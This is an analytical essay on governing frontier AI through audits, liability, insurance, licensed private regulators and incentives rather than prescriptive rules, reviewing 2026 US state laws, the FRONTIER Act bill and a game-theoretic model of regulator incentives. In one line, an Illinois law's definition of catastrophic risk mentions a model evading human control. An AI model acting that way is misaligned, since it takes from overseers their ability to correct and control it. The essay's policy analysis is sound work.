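# Audits, liability and incentives as alternatives to prescriptive regulation of frontier AI: the case for and against

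## Rules, audits and incentives: the ways to govern a risky technology

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. US laws of 2026 identify them as those that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Governments can try to limit the dangers of these models through prescriptive regulation, in which the state specifies in advance what a company must or must not do. They can also rely on independent audits, liability (the duty to pay for harm), insurance and rewards for good conduct. Some scholars, companies and lawmakers prefer these alternatives because they expect them to keep up with the technology better than written rules do. Critics reply that AI audits lack agreed standards, that auditors will be lenient with the developers who pay them, and that no lawsuit can compensate for a catastrophe.

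Several of these approaches are already in use. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In December 2026 six companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

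### Who bears the harm

We can compare the instruments using one example, in which a person with little training in biology asks an AI model for help making a biological weapon. Lawmakers take this danger seriously, and every US state bill in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, covers biological weapons.

The developer can make the attacker's task harder by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations for them, guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, or delaying the release. Each of these measures takes money or time, and a model that refuses too readily will also refuse honest biologists.

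If the attack succeeds, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the developer. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who profit from the activity. Companies left to themselves tend to cause too much of this harm, as Coglianese and Lazer explain in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), because their private interest overlaps only partly with everyone else's. The overlap is large for a food company, which will not stay in business for long if it poisons its customers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that frontier AI is different. He points out that the buyers of an ordinary product are usually the people it might injure, so they insist on safety, whereas much of the risk from frontier AI falls on third parties who never consented to it. A developer still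 has reasons to be careful, because it could lose its reputation and its own staff could be harmed, but nothing guarantees that these motives match the size of the risk.

### How each instrument would act

Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by whether the state intervenes when a company plans, when it acts, or when the results appear.

Under a prescriptive rule, the state usually steps in at the acting stage. It might order every frontier developer to remove certain virology papers from its training data, or to run a filter of a stated design over every conversation. Inspectors can easily check compliance, and every company knows what it must do. But the regulator has to know which safeguard works. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such rules demand too much in some places and too little in others, and that a company required to use one technology has little reason to look for a better one.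 A filter designed for chat, for example, might miss a model that operates laboratory software by itself. US legislators have dropped at least one such duty. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a "kill switch" provision on the full shutdown of dangerous models, but CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

Under outcome-based regulation, the state sets only the required result and leaves the choice of safeguard to the company or to a private regulator. It might require that no model give an untrained person substantial help towards a biological weapon. This approach depends on being able to measure the result. Canada's toy rules, for example, contain a usable measure. A tester holds a soft toy's outer fabric at 45 degrees and touches it with a flame. The toy fails if the fabric ignites within one second and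 the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The manufacturer may use any fabric that passes. Hadfield and Clark cite this test in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) to show that AI law has no comparable figure for a "fair" or "robust" model, or for an acceptable level of risk. A regulator also cannot wait and count biological attacks, so it would have to rely on tests that stand in for the outcome. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says tests that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously hard to build.

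Management-based regulation avoids both difficulties. The state requires a company to plan for its hazards by identifying them, choosing its own controls, monitoring those controls and keeping records. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture imposed such a duty on meat and poultry plants, because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses. Each plant must find the points in its process where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, and decide in advance what to do when a reading crosses the limit. Chemical plants came under a similar duty in 1992, after an accident at Bhopal in India had killed more than 2,000 people.

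In the biological weapon case, this duty would require the developer to write down how its model might help an attacker, which test result calls for stronger safeguards, what those safeguards are, and who may approve a release. A published plan of this kind for catastrophic risks is called a frontier AI framework. Hadfield and Clark observe that nearly all Western AI regulation so far, mandatory or voluntary, is management-based.

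Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring companies to plan suits an industry where the state cannot easily measure the results and cannot settle on one method for every company, because the companies differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI meets both conditions, the second because models change so fast. But a company that knows more than its regulator can write a plan that costs it very little. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals shows how weak the requirement can be. Companies must draw up a plan to use less of these chemicals and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but the law does not require them to carry the plan out, and the public never sees it.

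An audit can accompany any of these rules. In an audit, an independent party examines a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Here the auditor might check that the product's filter is the one the developer described, read the records of the biological tests, and interview the people who approved the release.

Liability needs no examiner until something goes wrong. If a model helped an attacker release a pathogen, the victims or their families could sue the developer. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays regardless. Either way, the prospect of paying should make it spend more on safeguards beforehand. The developer's liability depends heavily on how the law treats misuse, since the attacker released the pathogen.

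Insurance shifts part of that bill to another company, which then has a reason to examine the risk closely. Weil proposes that the state require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would base the premium on what it can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys the model. It could also refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a faulty safeguard.

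A reward makes it profitable for developers to be careful. The government could give a tax credit for spending on biological safeguards, or buy models only from developers whose safeguards have passed an examination. It could also offer a safe harbor, which is legal protection for a company that meets a stated condition. A developer that does not want the reward can ignore it.

### Before the harm and after it

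Rules, audits and duties to plan apply before anyone is hurt. Sometimes the state requires only information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers above the 10^26 threshold to share the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, including help with biological weapons. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, although the prospect of it is supposed to make developers careful beforehand. Under this approach, nobody in government has to know the right precaution in advance. The developer, which knows the most about its own model, chooses the precaution and pays damages if it chose badly.

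Liability cannot fully deter developers from risking the worst biological attacks. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at an estimated $16 trillion and accepts that an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. No developer could pay that, which would make it judgment-proof: the threat of damages does not fully deter a company that cannot pay them. Weil concludes that even unlimited liability after the event would give developers too little reason to prevent the worst cases. His concession carries weight because he has spent his career on AI defending liability. Preventing the worst attacks is therefore left mostly to measures that act beforehand, and insurance can do this only up to the losses that insurers can pay.

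### What separates an audit from its neighbours

People use "audit", "evaluation", "certification" and "inspection" loosely, which matters because a company can truthfully report that outsiders tested its model even if no one has done an audit.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, biologists might ask the model questions about growing pathogens and grade its answers. The score applies to one version of one model. It does not establish that customers get the same version, that the developer ran the test before release, or that a thief could not copy the weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company's risk from one part of its system. Their proposed audits include evaluations but also verify specific claims by the company.

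Developers sometimes use outside testers to add to their own capacity rather than to check their claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists this among the uses of third-party assessment, for instance when a developer lacks specialists or needs more staff during a busy period of testing. A biologist brought in on those terms does useful work, but it is closer to contract research than to an audit.

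A certification is a statement that a product or company meets a standard. It can be based on an audit but does not have to be. Hadfield and Clark note that most providers of high-risk systems can certify themselves under the European Union's AI Act.

Finally, a government inspector answers to the state and has a legal right to enter. US environmental inspectors may arrive at a chemical plant unannounced to check whether it has a risk plan and follows it. Their agency has also tried using private auditors for this work, including engineers employed by insurers. Government and private examiners can therefore carry out the same checks, but they answer to different parties and have different powers.

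### What makes an audit work

An audit needs criteria, access, an independent examiner and a consequence for a bad finding. If any one is missing, the others lose most of their value.

An auditor needs clear criteria to judge a company against. A developer whose framework promises "appropriate" biological safeguards can hardly fail an audit. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its framework or the law requires. If the developer wrote the criteria, it can pass by faithfully following a weak plan, even when the criteria are precise. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough requires a separate adequacy assessment.

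Access for outside assessors is especially important for biological weapons. Developers withhold the details of how they think an attack might go, to avoid instructing attackers, so the public cannot check their work. Yet Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still use only public information and public products. When developers do give more access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

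Independence means that an auditor loses nothing by reporting bad news. An auditor who hopes the same developer will hire them again next year could lose that contract.

An audit's findings must also have consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, discusses a framework built around a mandatory test of each new model by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, even if it found that the model gives detailed help with a pathogen, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The pledges to the White House are weaker still, since they are voluntary and, as Stan notes, set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

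The consequences of an audit nearly always come from someone other than the auditor. A regulator can fine the company or stop the release, a court can treat the report as evidence of carelessness, an insurer can raise the premium, and a customer can stop buying. It is therefore doubtful that auditing alone can govern anything.

### Replacing rules or carrying them out

Some advocates of audits and incentives think these instruments should replace prescriptive rules (the replacement thesis), while others think they should carry out or add to what the state requires (the supplement thesis). Participants in the debate often confuse the two.

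Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, comes closest to arguing that these alternatives should replace prescriptive regulation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that developers could choose to have private bodies certify their standard of care, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model, for example to make a biological weapon. The private bodies would write the technical rules, but the government would still authorise and oversee them. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits and government purchasing for a more practical reason, which is that mandates have little political support. That argument would lose its force if the support returned.

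The view that these alternatives should supplement regulation has more defenders. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing complements regulation rather than replacing it, and that it needs meaningful standards which companies have strong incentives to meet. Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, of Anthropic, want licensed private regulators to pursue outcomes that governments set. They propose this as an addition and do not expect it to suit every case. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the state a larger role by having the government examine developers itself and supervise the private verifiers who check compliance. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend California's arrangement, under which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify the companies'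 claims.

The camps overlap. Ball and Weil are both among the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, though according to the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in it. Weil's position is between the two camps. He would let insurers, not officials, judge which models are safe, but keep public oversight for the extreme risks that insurance premiums don't reflect.

The two theses need different evidence. Defenders of replacement have to show that auditors, courts and insurers would keep a model from helping the attacker even where no public rule requires it. The supplement thesis requires only that they improve on what officials could manage alone. The most common argument in the debate, that written rules go out of date, supports leaving the technical detail to people who can update it faster than a legislature can, but it does not show that the state should stop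 requiring the result.

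## Private regulators and the claim that they adapt faster than rules

Hadfield and Clark's "regulatory market" is the most fully developed plan for leaving technical detail to private bodies while the state keeps control of the results. They first circulated the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2, and published the full version in 2026.

### How a regulatory market would work

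The government first sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, once they have shown that their methods can achieve the outcome. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from one of them, but it can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator can write requirements for its clients, monitor them and, if the government authorises it, collect fines.

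The government also audits the private regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest that in banking, for example, officials could randomly sample transactions from one regulator's clients to see how much money laundering got through. If the results were poor, the government could suspend the regulator's licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Their worked example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would decide which companies get a licence. At first they would apply the general principle that a company's work must justify "high confidence" that even the most advanced attacks could not get a model to help non-state groups make biological weapons. The experts would decide what counts as "high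 confidence", review the licensed companies often, and add more specific requirements or numerical measures as they learned more.

The licence is supposed to stop companies from shopping for weak oversight. Every private regulator has to achieve the same outcome, so in theory they compete only on cost and efficiency. That works if the government can tell whether a regulator achieved the outcome. Officials can count car accidents, but a year without a biological attack is no evidence that a red-teaming company did its job well. For risks like biological attacks, which matter most here, the government would have to rely on the expert group's judgment instead of a measured outcome.

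Ball borrows much of this design for his voluntary scheme, in which a private body would audit each participating developer once a year. A government commission could license and investigate the private bodies and revoke their licences, but it would not have broad power to write rules.

### Why private bodies might keep up better

The argument that private regulators adapt faster than rules starts from the premise that developers understand their models better than any agency does. Hadfield and Clark doubt that hiring more experts would close this gap. They expect that overseeing AI will require AI tools, and they think public employees lack the incentives and funding to invent them. A market with paying customers would attract investors and give engineers at AI companies a reason to leave and start firms that check their former employers.

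Ball adds that agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that legislatures often fail to fund them. His example is the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported the controls, yet the agency lacked money and used outdated computer systems. He is more cautious about claiming that agencies struggle to hire skilled staff, because the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired good people.

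Fixed rules also become outdated. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year, and he expects the cost of an expensive capability to fall roughly tenfold within about 12 months. He also points to rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation. Many of these thresholds would have missed the new "reasoning" models, which developers improved through extensive extra training after the main run, even though these models were plainly among the most capable. US laws of 2026 still use such a threshold.

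A private body, by contrast, can change its tests without waiting for a vote. Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang argue similarly in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers, auditors and private standards together could push companies towards safety faster than legislation could. The three founded a company that insures AI agents (Goldman, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025), so they would profit if governments took their advice. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Many of the people making this argument have something to gain from it, though that doesn't make it wrong.

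The premises about knowledge and ageing are fairly strong, but they show only that private regulators could keep up. A private regulator also needs a reason to spend money on better tests when its clients might prefer worse ones.

### Paying private regulators to be careful

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies that problem with a mathematical game. Two AI companies race to bring a valuable new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main example, but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that would lose it the prize. Before the companies decide, a private regulator chooses how much to invest in catching unsafe companies. A careful regulator spends 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one spends nothing and catches nobody. A company that gets caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe company.

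Suppose the prize is worth 100 per year of development to a company that works safely, and safety costs 1. With no oversight, two safe companies can each expect 49. If one of them cheats, it reaches the prize one and a half times as fast, which makes the prize worth 150 a year, but it has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so it can expect 60. Its safe rival pays for safety and gets nothing. If both cheat, each can expect only 30. Each company is therefore tempted to cheat, even though both would do better if neither did.

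A careful regulator removes the temptation to cheat, because cheating against a safe rival now brings in about 44, less than the 49 from staying safe.

Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for conditions in which society would gain from safety but companies race anyway. At this speed advantage, the zone covers disaster risks from about a third to nearly 80%. Above that range, companies are careful for their own sake, while below it, the benefit of getting the technology earlier outweighs the danger in the model.

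The government wants careful regulators but cannot tell them apart from lax ones in advance. If it simply paid every regulator a fixed sum, being lax would remain cheaper. Bova and colleagues compare two other ways of paying. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2, the regulator's expected profit depends on how the companies behave:

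| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | Vigilant incentive, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because companies notice how much effort the regulator makes. When the regulator is careful, companies comply, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses its investment. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cheating. A larger bounty would make it profitable to pursue companies that always cheat, but a regulator that deterred all cheating would still earn no bounty. Bounties could also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations.

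The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence. When companies respond to the regulator's effort, a careful regulator earns 0.2 and a lax one ends up with nothing. If lax regulators never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful.

The researchers then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, regulators became lax and companies in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many regulators became careful, but some did not, because a regulator earns more by slacking once companies are reliably safe (top row of the table). The unsafe behaviour can then return.

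This is a useful warning about how to pay private regulators, but it isn't evidence that they adapt quickly, because the chance of catching an unsafe company stays fixed however much the technology changes. Each company in the game is also assigned a regulator, so it can't shop for a lenient one. The vigilant incentive works only if the government can discover violations that the private regulator missed, and for that the government needs its own inspectors and expertise.

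Bova and colleagues also compare private regulators with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government regulator does better in the dilemma zone, where it deters all unsafe behaviour. It does worse elsewhere because it stays strict even when society would gain from letting companies take risks. Private regulators tend to give up in those cases, which the researchers count as an advantage. But the researchers also find that overregulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough. An AI-assisted biological attack would do very large harm to outsiders, so the model gives little reason to prefer private regulators for that risk.

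### Competition and leniency

When companies can choose their regulator, competition may reward the most lenient one. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold securities shopped for an agency that would rate those securities highly, and the agencies were under pressure to give favorable ratings. Hadfield and Clark cite the same failure but put more of the blame on the state, because the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and no government body formally oversaw them.

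Competition between private regulators could in principle raise standards instead. Bova and colleagues mention that a company might pay extra for a prestigious regulator to win its customers' trust. This is less likely if the danger falls mostly on people who are not customers.

Hadfield and Clark propose to keep private regulators honest by limiting each one's market share, making it easy for companies to switch between them, and relying on competitors to expose cheating. They also expect the government's job to become easier, because it might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This works less well for frontier AI, where there are few companies. Only six signed the White House pledges of December 2026. A government that licensed five private regulators for them would have about as many bodies to supervise as before, and each regulator would depend on one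 or two clients. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market of regulators.

Under Ball's remedy, if a lax private body loses its licence, all the developers it certified lose their protection from misuse lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore avoid a body known for leniency, since a disaster caused by another of the body's clients could expose the careful developer to lawsuits. But the industry is so small that revoking one licence could strip protection from half of the country's frontier developers at once, which might make the penalty too severe to use. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and wants it kept for serious misconduct, so a private body that was only somewhat too lenient would probably keep its licence.

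Weil objects that policing the verifiers takes the expertise that governments are supposed to lack. If the state could reliably check the verifiers' technical judgments, it would need them much less. Hadfield and Clark partly agree and say governments will need more technical experts of their own. But checking a test is usually easier than inventing one, and a small expert office might be able to do it. Weil would instead give the job to insurers, who lose money when they are too lenient.

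### How long recent laws have taken

No market of licensed private regulators for frontier AI has run long enough to measure how quickly it adapts. But we can compare how long recent rules and audit requirements took to become binding.

| Type | Measure | Enacted or announced | First effect | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | California's SB 53, on safety plans and incident reports | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 3 months |
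| Rule | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | June 13, 2024 | August 2, 2025 | 14 months |
| Rule | EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | June 13, 2024 | December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | 42 and 50 months |
| Rule | Colorado's AI Act | May 17, 2024 | Planned for February 2026, postponed to June 2026; legislators then replaced the Act | No lasting start date |
| Audit | Illinois audit duty | 2026 | January 2028 | More than a year |
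| Audit | California's auditor registry, AB 1405 | September 9, 2026 | By January 1, 2029 | Up to 28 months |
| Audit | White House pledges to hire auditors | December 2026 | End of December 2026, not binding | Less than a month |

Critics of written rules can point to Colorado and to the EU's high-risk duties, which cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices. The EU set those duties to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, then postponed them by 16 and 12 months through an amendment that came into force in July 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on time, although the Act gave companies another year before the European Commission could fine them.

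But audit laws have not been faster. SB 53, which had the shortest wait of any binding measure in the table, took effect three months after the Governor of California (2025) signed it at the end of September. California's registry of AI auditors may take nine times as long. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a record of the bill and its amendments, gives January 1, 2029 as the deadline for the registry and as the date from which unregistered auditors may not do the audits the bill covers. An earlier draft, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, had set January 1, 2027, so the deadline slipped by two years before the bill had passed.

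A registry also does not require developers to get audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's new laws are a first step toward building the infrastructure for later audit requirements. One of them, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verifiers and takes effect in January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

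How soon a measure takes effect seems to depend more on how much it demands than on whether it is a rule or an audit. SB 53 could start quickly because it requires developers to publish and follow safety plans that they write themselves. The White House pledges were quick because they needed no vote and created no legal duty. The EU's high-risk duties were delayed mainly because they depend on detailed technical standards that private standards bodies had not finished writing. An audit requirement has a similar problem, since someone has to train the auditors and agree on what they will check.

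All the binding audit measures here come from legislatures, so they face the same delays as other laws. They show how long a mandatory audit system takes to start, but not how quickly auditors will improve their methods once it is running.

### Revising a standard once it exists

The better version of the speed argument is that a private regulator can revise its tests faster than a legislature can revise a law. A private regulator that learns on Monday of a new way to get past a model's safeguards could add it to its tests by Friday. The argument is convincing for details of this kind.

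But governments don't have to put such details in a statute. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates to the law every year, although the legislature must vote on them. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission adjust the computing threshold for its strictest general-purpose duties without a new law.

China offers the clearest evidence that a government can write detailed AI standards in about a year. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a state standards committee had turned them into numerical tests, as Hadfield and Clark describe. A developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody yet knows how these tests affect the quality and cost of the models.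 A one-party state can intervene in companies in ways that a democracy cannot.

There is little evidence that private bodies revise their standards faster than governments revise rules, though finance provides some. After the 2008 crisis, governments required banks to report much more about their risks, and private firms quickly built software to help them comply. But new government rules created the demand for that software, so the example supports using private firms to carry out regulation more than it supports replacing regulation with them. Regulators were slower to use technology to supervise banks. In 2014 the Bank of England's chief economist imagined officials watching the global flow of money in nearly real time on a wall of monitors. Hadfield and Clark report that some experiments had begun by 2021.

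Private bodies can also react quickly in unhelpful ways. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers are excluding AI from their policies instead of setting the standards under which they would cover it. A private body that can revise its standards at will can weaken them as easily as strengthen them, whereas a slow public procedure gives outsiders time to notice and object.

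### The case for binding rules

Some defenders of regulation accept that detailed rules go out of date but do not conclude that private bodies should write the standards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, treats regulation as a spectrum from broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe, to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make companies' obligations clearer, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but enforcing them takes more work and judgment.

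Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with mandatory principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up their own expertise. As people learn which safety practices work, regulators should probably make the requirements more specific. This approach would give the state much of the flexibility that Hadfield and Clark want from a market. But it requires a capable public agency, which Ball doubts the United States will fund. So the two camps disagree less about whether fixed rules become outdated than about whether governments can become competent in time.

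The other main argument for binding rules is that they can stop a race. In the game described earlier, each company could expect 49 if both were safe, but either could get 60 by cheating. A careful company that knows this may still be left with nothing because its rival cheats. Better tests don't solve the problem if the rival can ignore the results. Something outside the companies has to make cheating unprofitable for all of them.

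Hadfield and Clark's plan can do this because it obliges every company to buy oversight, whereas the White House pledges cannot because they are voluntary. Ball's plan falls in between, since a developer that stays out still faces ordinary lawsuits over misuse of its models, which may or may not keep it careful. Bova and colleagues note that voluntary safety agreements among companies can reduce racing but don't account for harm to outsiders. They conclude that these agreements cannot replace government targets where that harm exists.

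A national rule also does not bind developers who work and sell elsewhere. Bova and colleagues doubt that large economies will enforce rules that put them behind their rivals. Hadfield and Clark hope that several countries could license the same private regulators, each holding them to its own required outcomes. A developer could then satisfy many governments through one set of tests, without a treaty. That would lower the cost of complying with strict rules in several countries, but would not give a government that wants to win the AI race a reason to adopt such rules.

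## What the audit laws, bills and pledges of 2026 require

Four measures from the second half of 2026 would bring outside examiners into AI companies. Only the Illinois law, which has been enacted and requires audits starting in 2028, is binding. Six companies have made pledges to the White House. A bill in Congress would create something close to a regulatory market for frontier AI, and a California legislator wants the state to assign evaluators to work inside the companies.

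### Illinois: an audit against the company's own plan

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This goes further than the earlier laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act borrows many of its duties from those laws (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

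The audit duty covers frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework that addresses ten topics, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the protection of its weights against theft, and the risks from models used only internally.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

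The developer picks its own auditor, which needs no licence. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements on frameworks and public reports, explains any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, such as whether the managers responsible for the framework have real authority. The law doesn't require anyone to judge whether the framework is good enough, so the auditor's task is narrower than the audit of "safety issues" described in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The same part of the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic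 risk, so the auditor may also have to check what the company tells the public.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but a company could still meet the requirement with processes designed to do too little.

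The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The law does not mention access to staff or computer systems, so an auditor who wanted to question the manager who approved a release, or to test the model directly, might have to negotiate for it. The developer can also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, and can require the auditor to read them on its premises. Such limits make sense for the records of biological weapons tests, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

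Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction where it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the law again guarantees them only a redacted version. The officials who decide whether to sue may therefore start with a document that the developer has redacted.

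A developer does not have to change anything after a bad report. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, skips the audit, misleads the public or fails to report an incident. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Victims cannot sue under the law, and no official can use it to halt a release.

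A developer that expects to fail an audit can also rewrite its framework. The law allows major changes at any time if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The publicity may discourage developers from weakening their frameworks, but one that did so openly and then followed the new version would pass the next audit.

### The FRONTIER Act: compliance and adequacy

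The U.S. House of Representatives has not passed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

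The bill sorts frontier developers by their size over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None required |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and ongoing adequacy assessment |

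Because this bill counts spending as well as revenue, it also covers well-funded start-ups. A company that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million would need an audit under the bill but not under the Illinois law.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This limit is odd, because more efficient algorithms may eventually make it possible to train a model that could help with a biological weapon using fewer than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary would have no power to bring that model under the law.

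The bill's annual compliance audit follows the Illinois version almost word for word, with two important changes. The auditor would get timely access to staff and systems as well as documents. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to write minimum requirements that every large developer's frontier AI framework must meet, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A developer could then no longer be sure of passing the audit by following an empty plan. How much this helps depends on the regulations, which could require particular tests for biological risks or merely repeat the bill's headings.

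Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI companies. The IVO would carry out an adequacy assessment, which would also cover models used only inside the company. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is largely a matter of judgment.

This part of the U.S. House of Representatives bill resembles Hadfield and Clark's plan for licensed private regulators. An applicant for an IVO licence submits its proposed tests, its procedure for prescribing fixes, and its method for keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also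 revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored.

Private bodies are supposed to adapt quickly, and these rules make doing so a condition of staying in business. The rules also depend on officials noticing when a body's methods are out of date, and Ball and others doubt that the government will have the expertise to do that. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences.

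An IVO has stronger access than an ordinary auditor. The developer must hand over unredacted records on request and keep its security restrictions narrow. The IVO's report describes any material limit on its access, so the developer cannot hide an obstruction. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days, and officials can challenge redactions they think go too far.

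If an IVO finds, for example, that a model's biological safeguards are too weak, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary must receive both the findings and the opinion within 30 days of the original report, and can order an extra assessment at any time. If an IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

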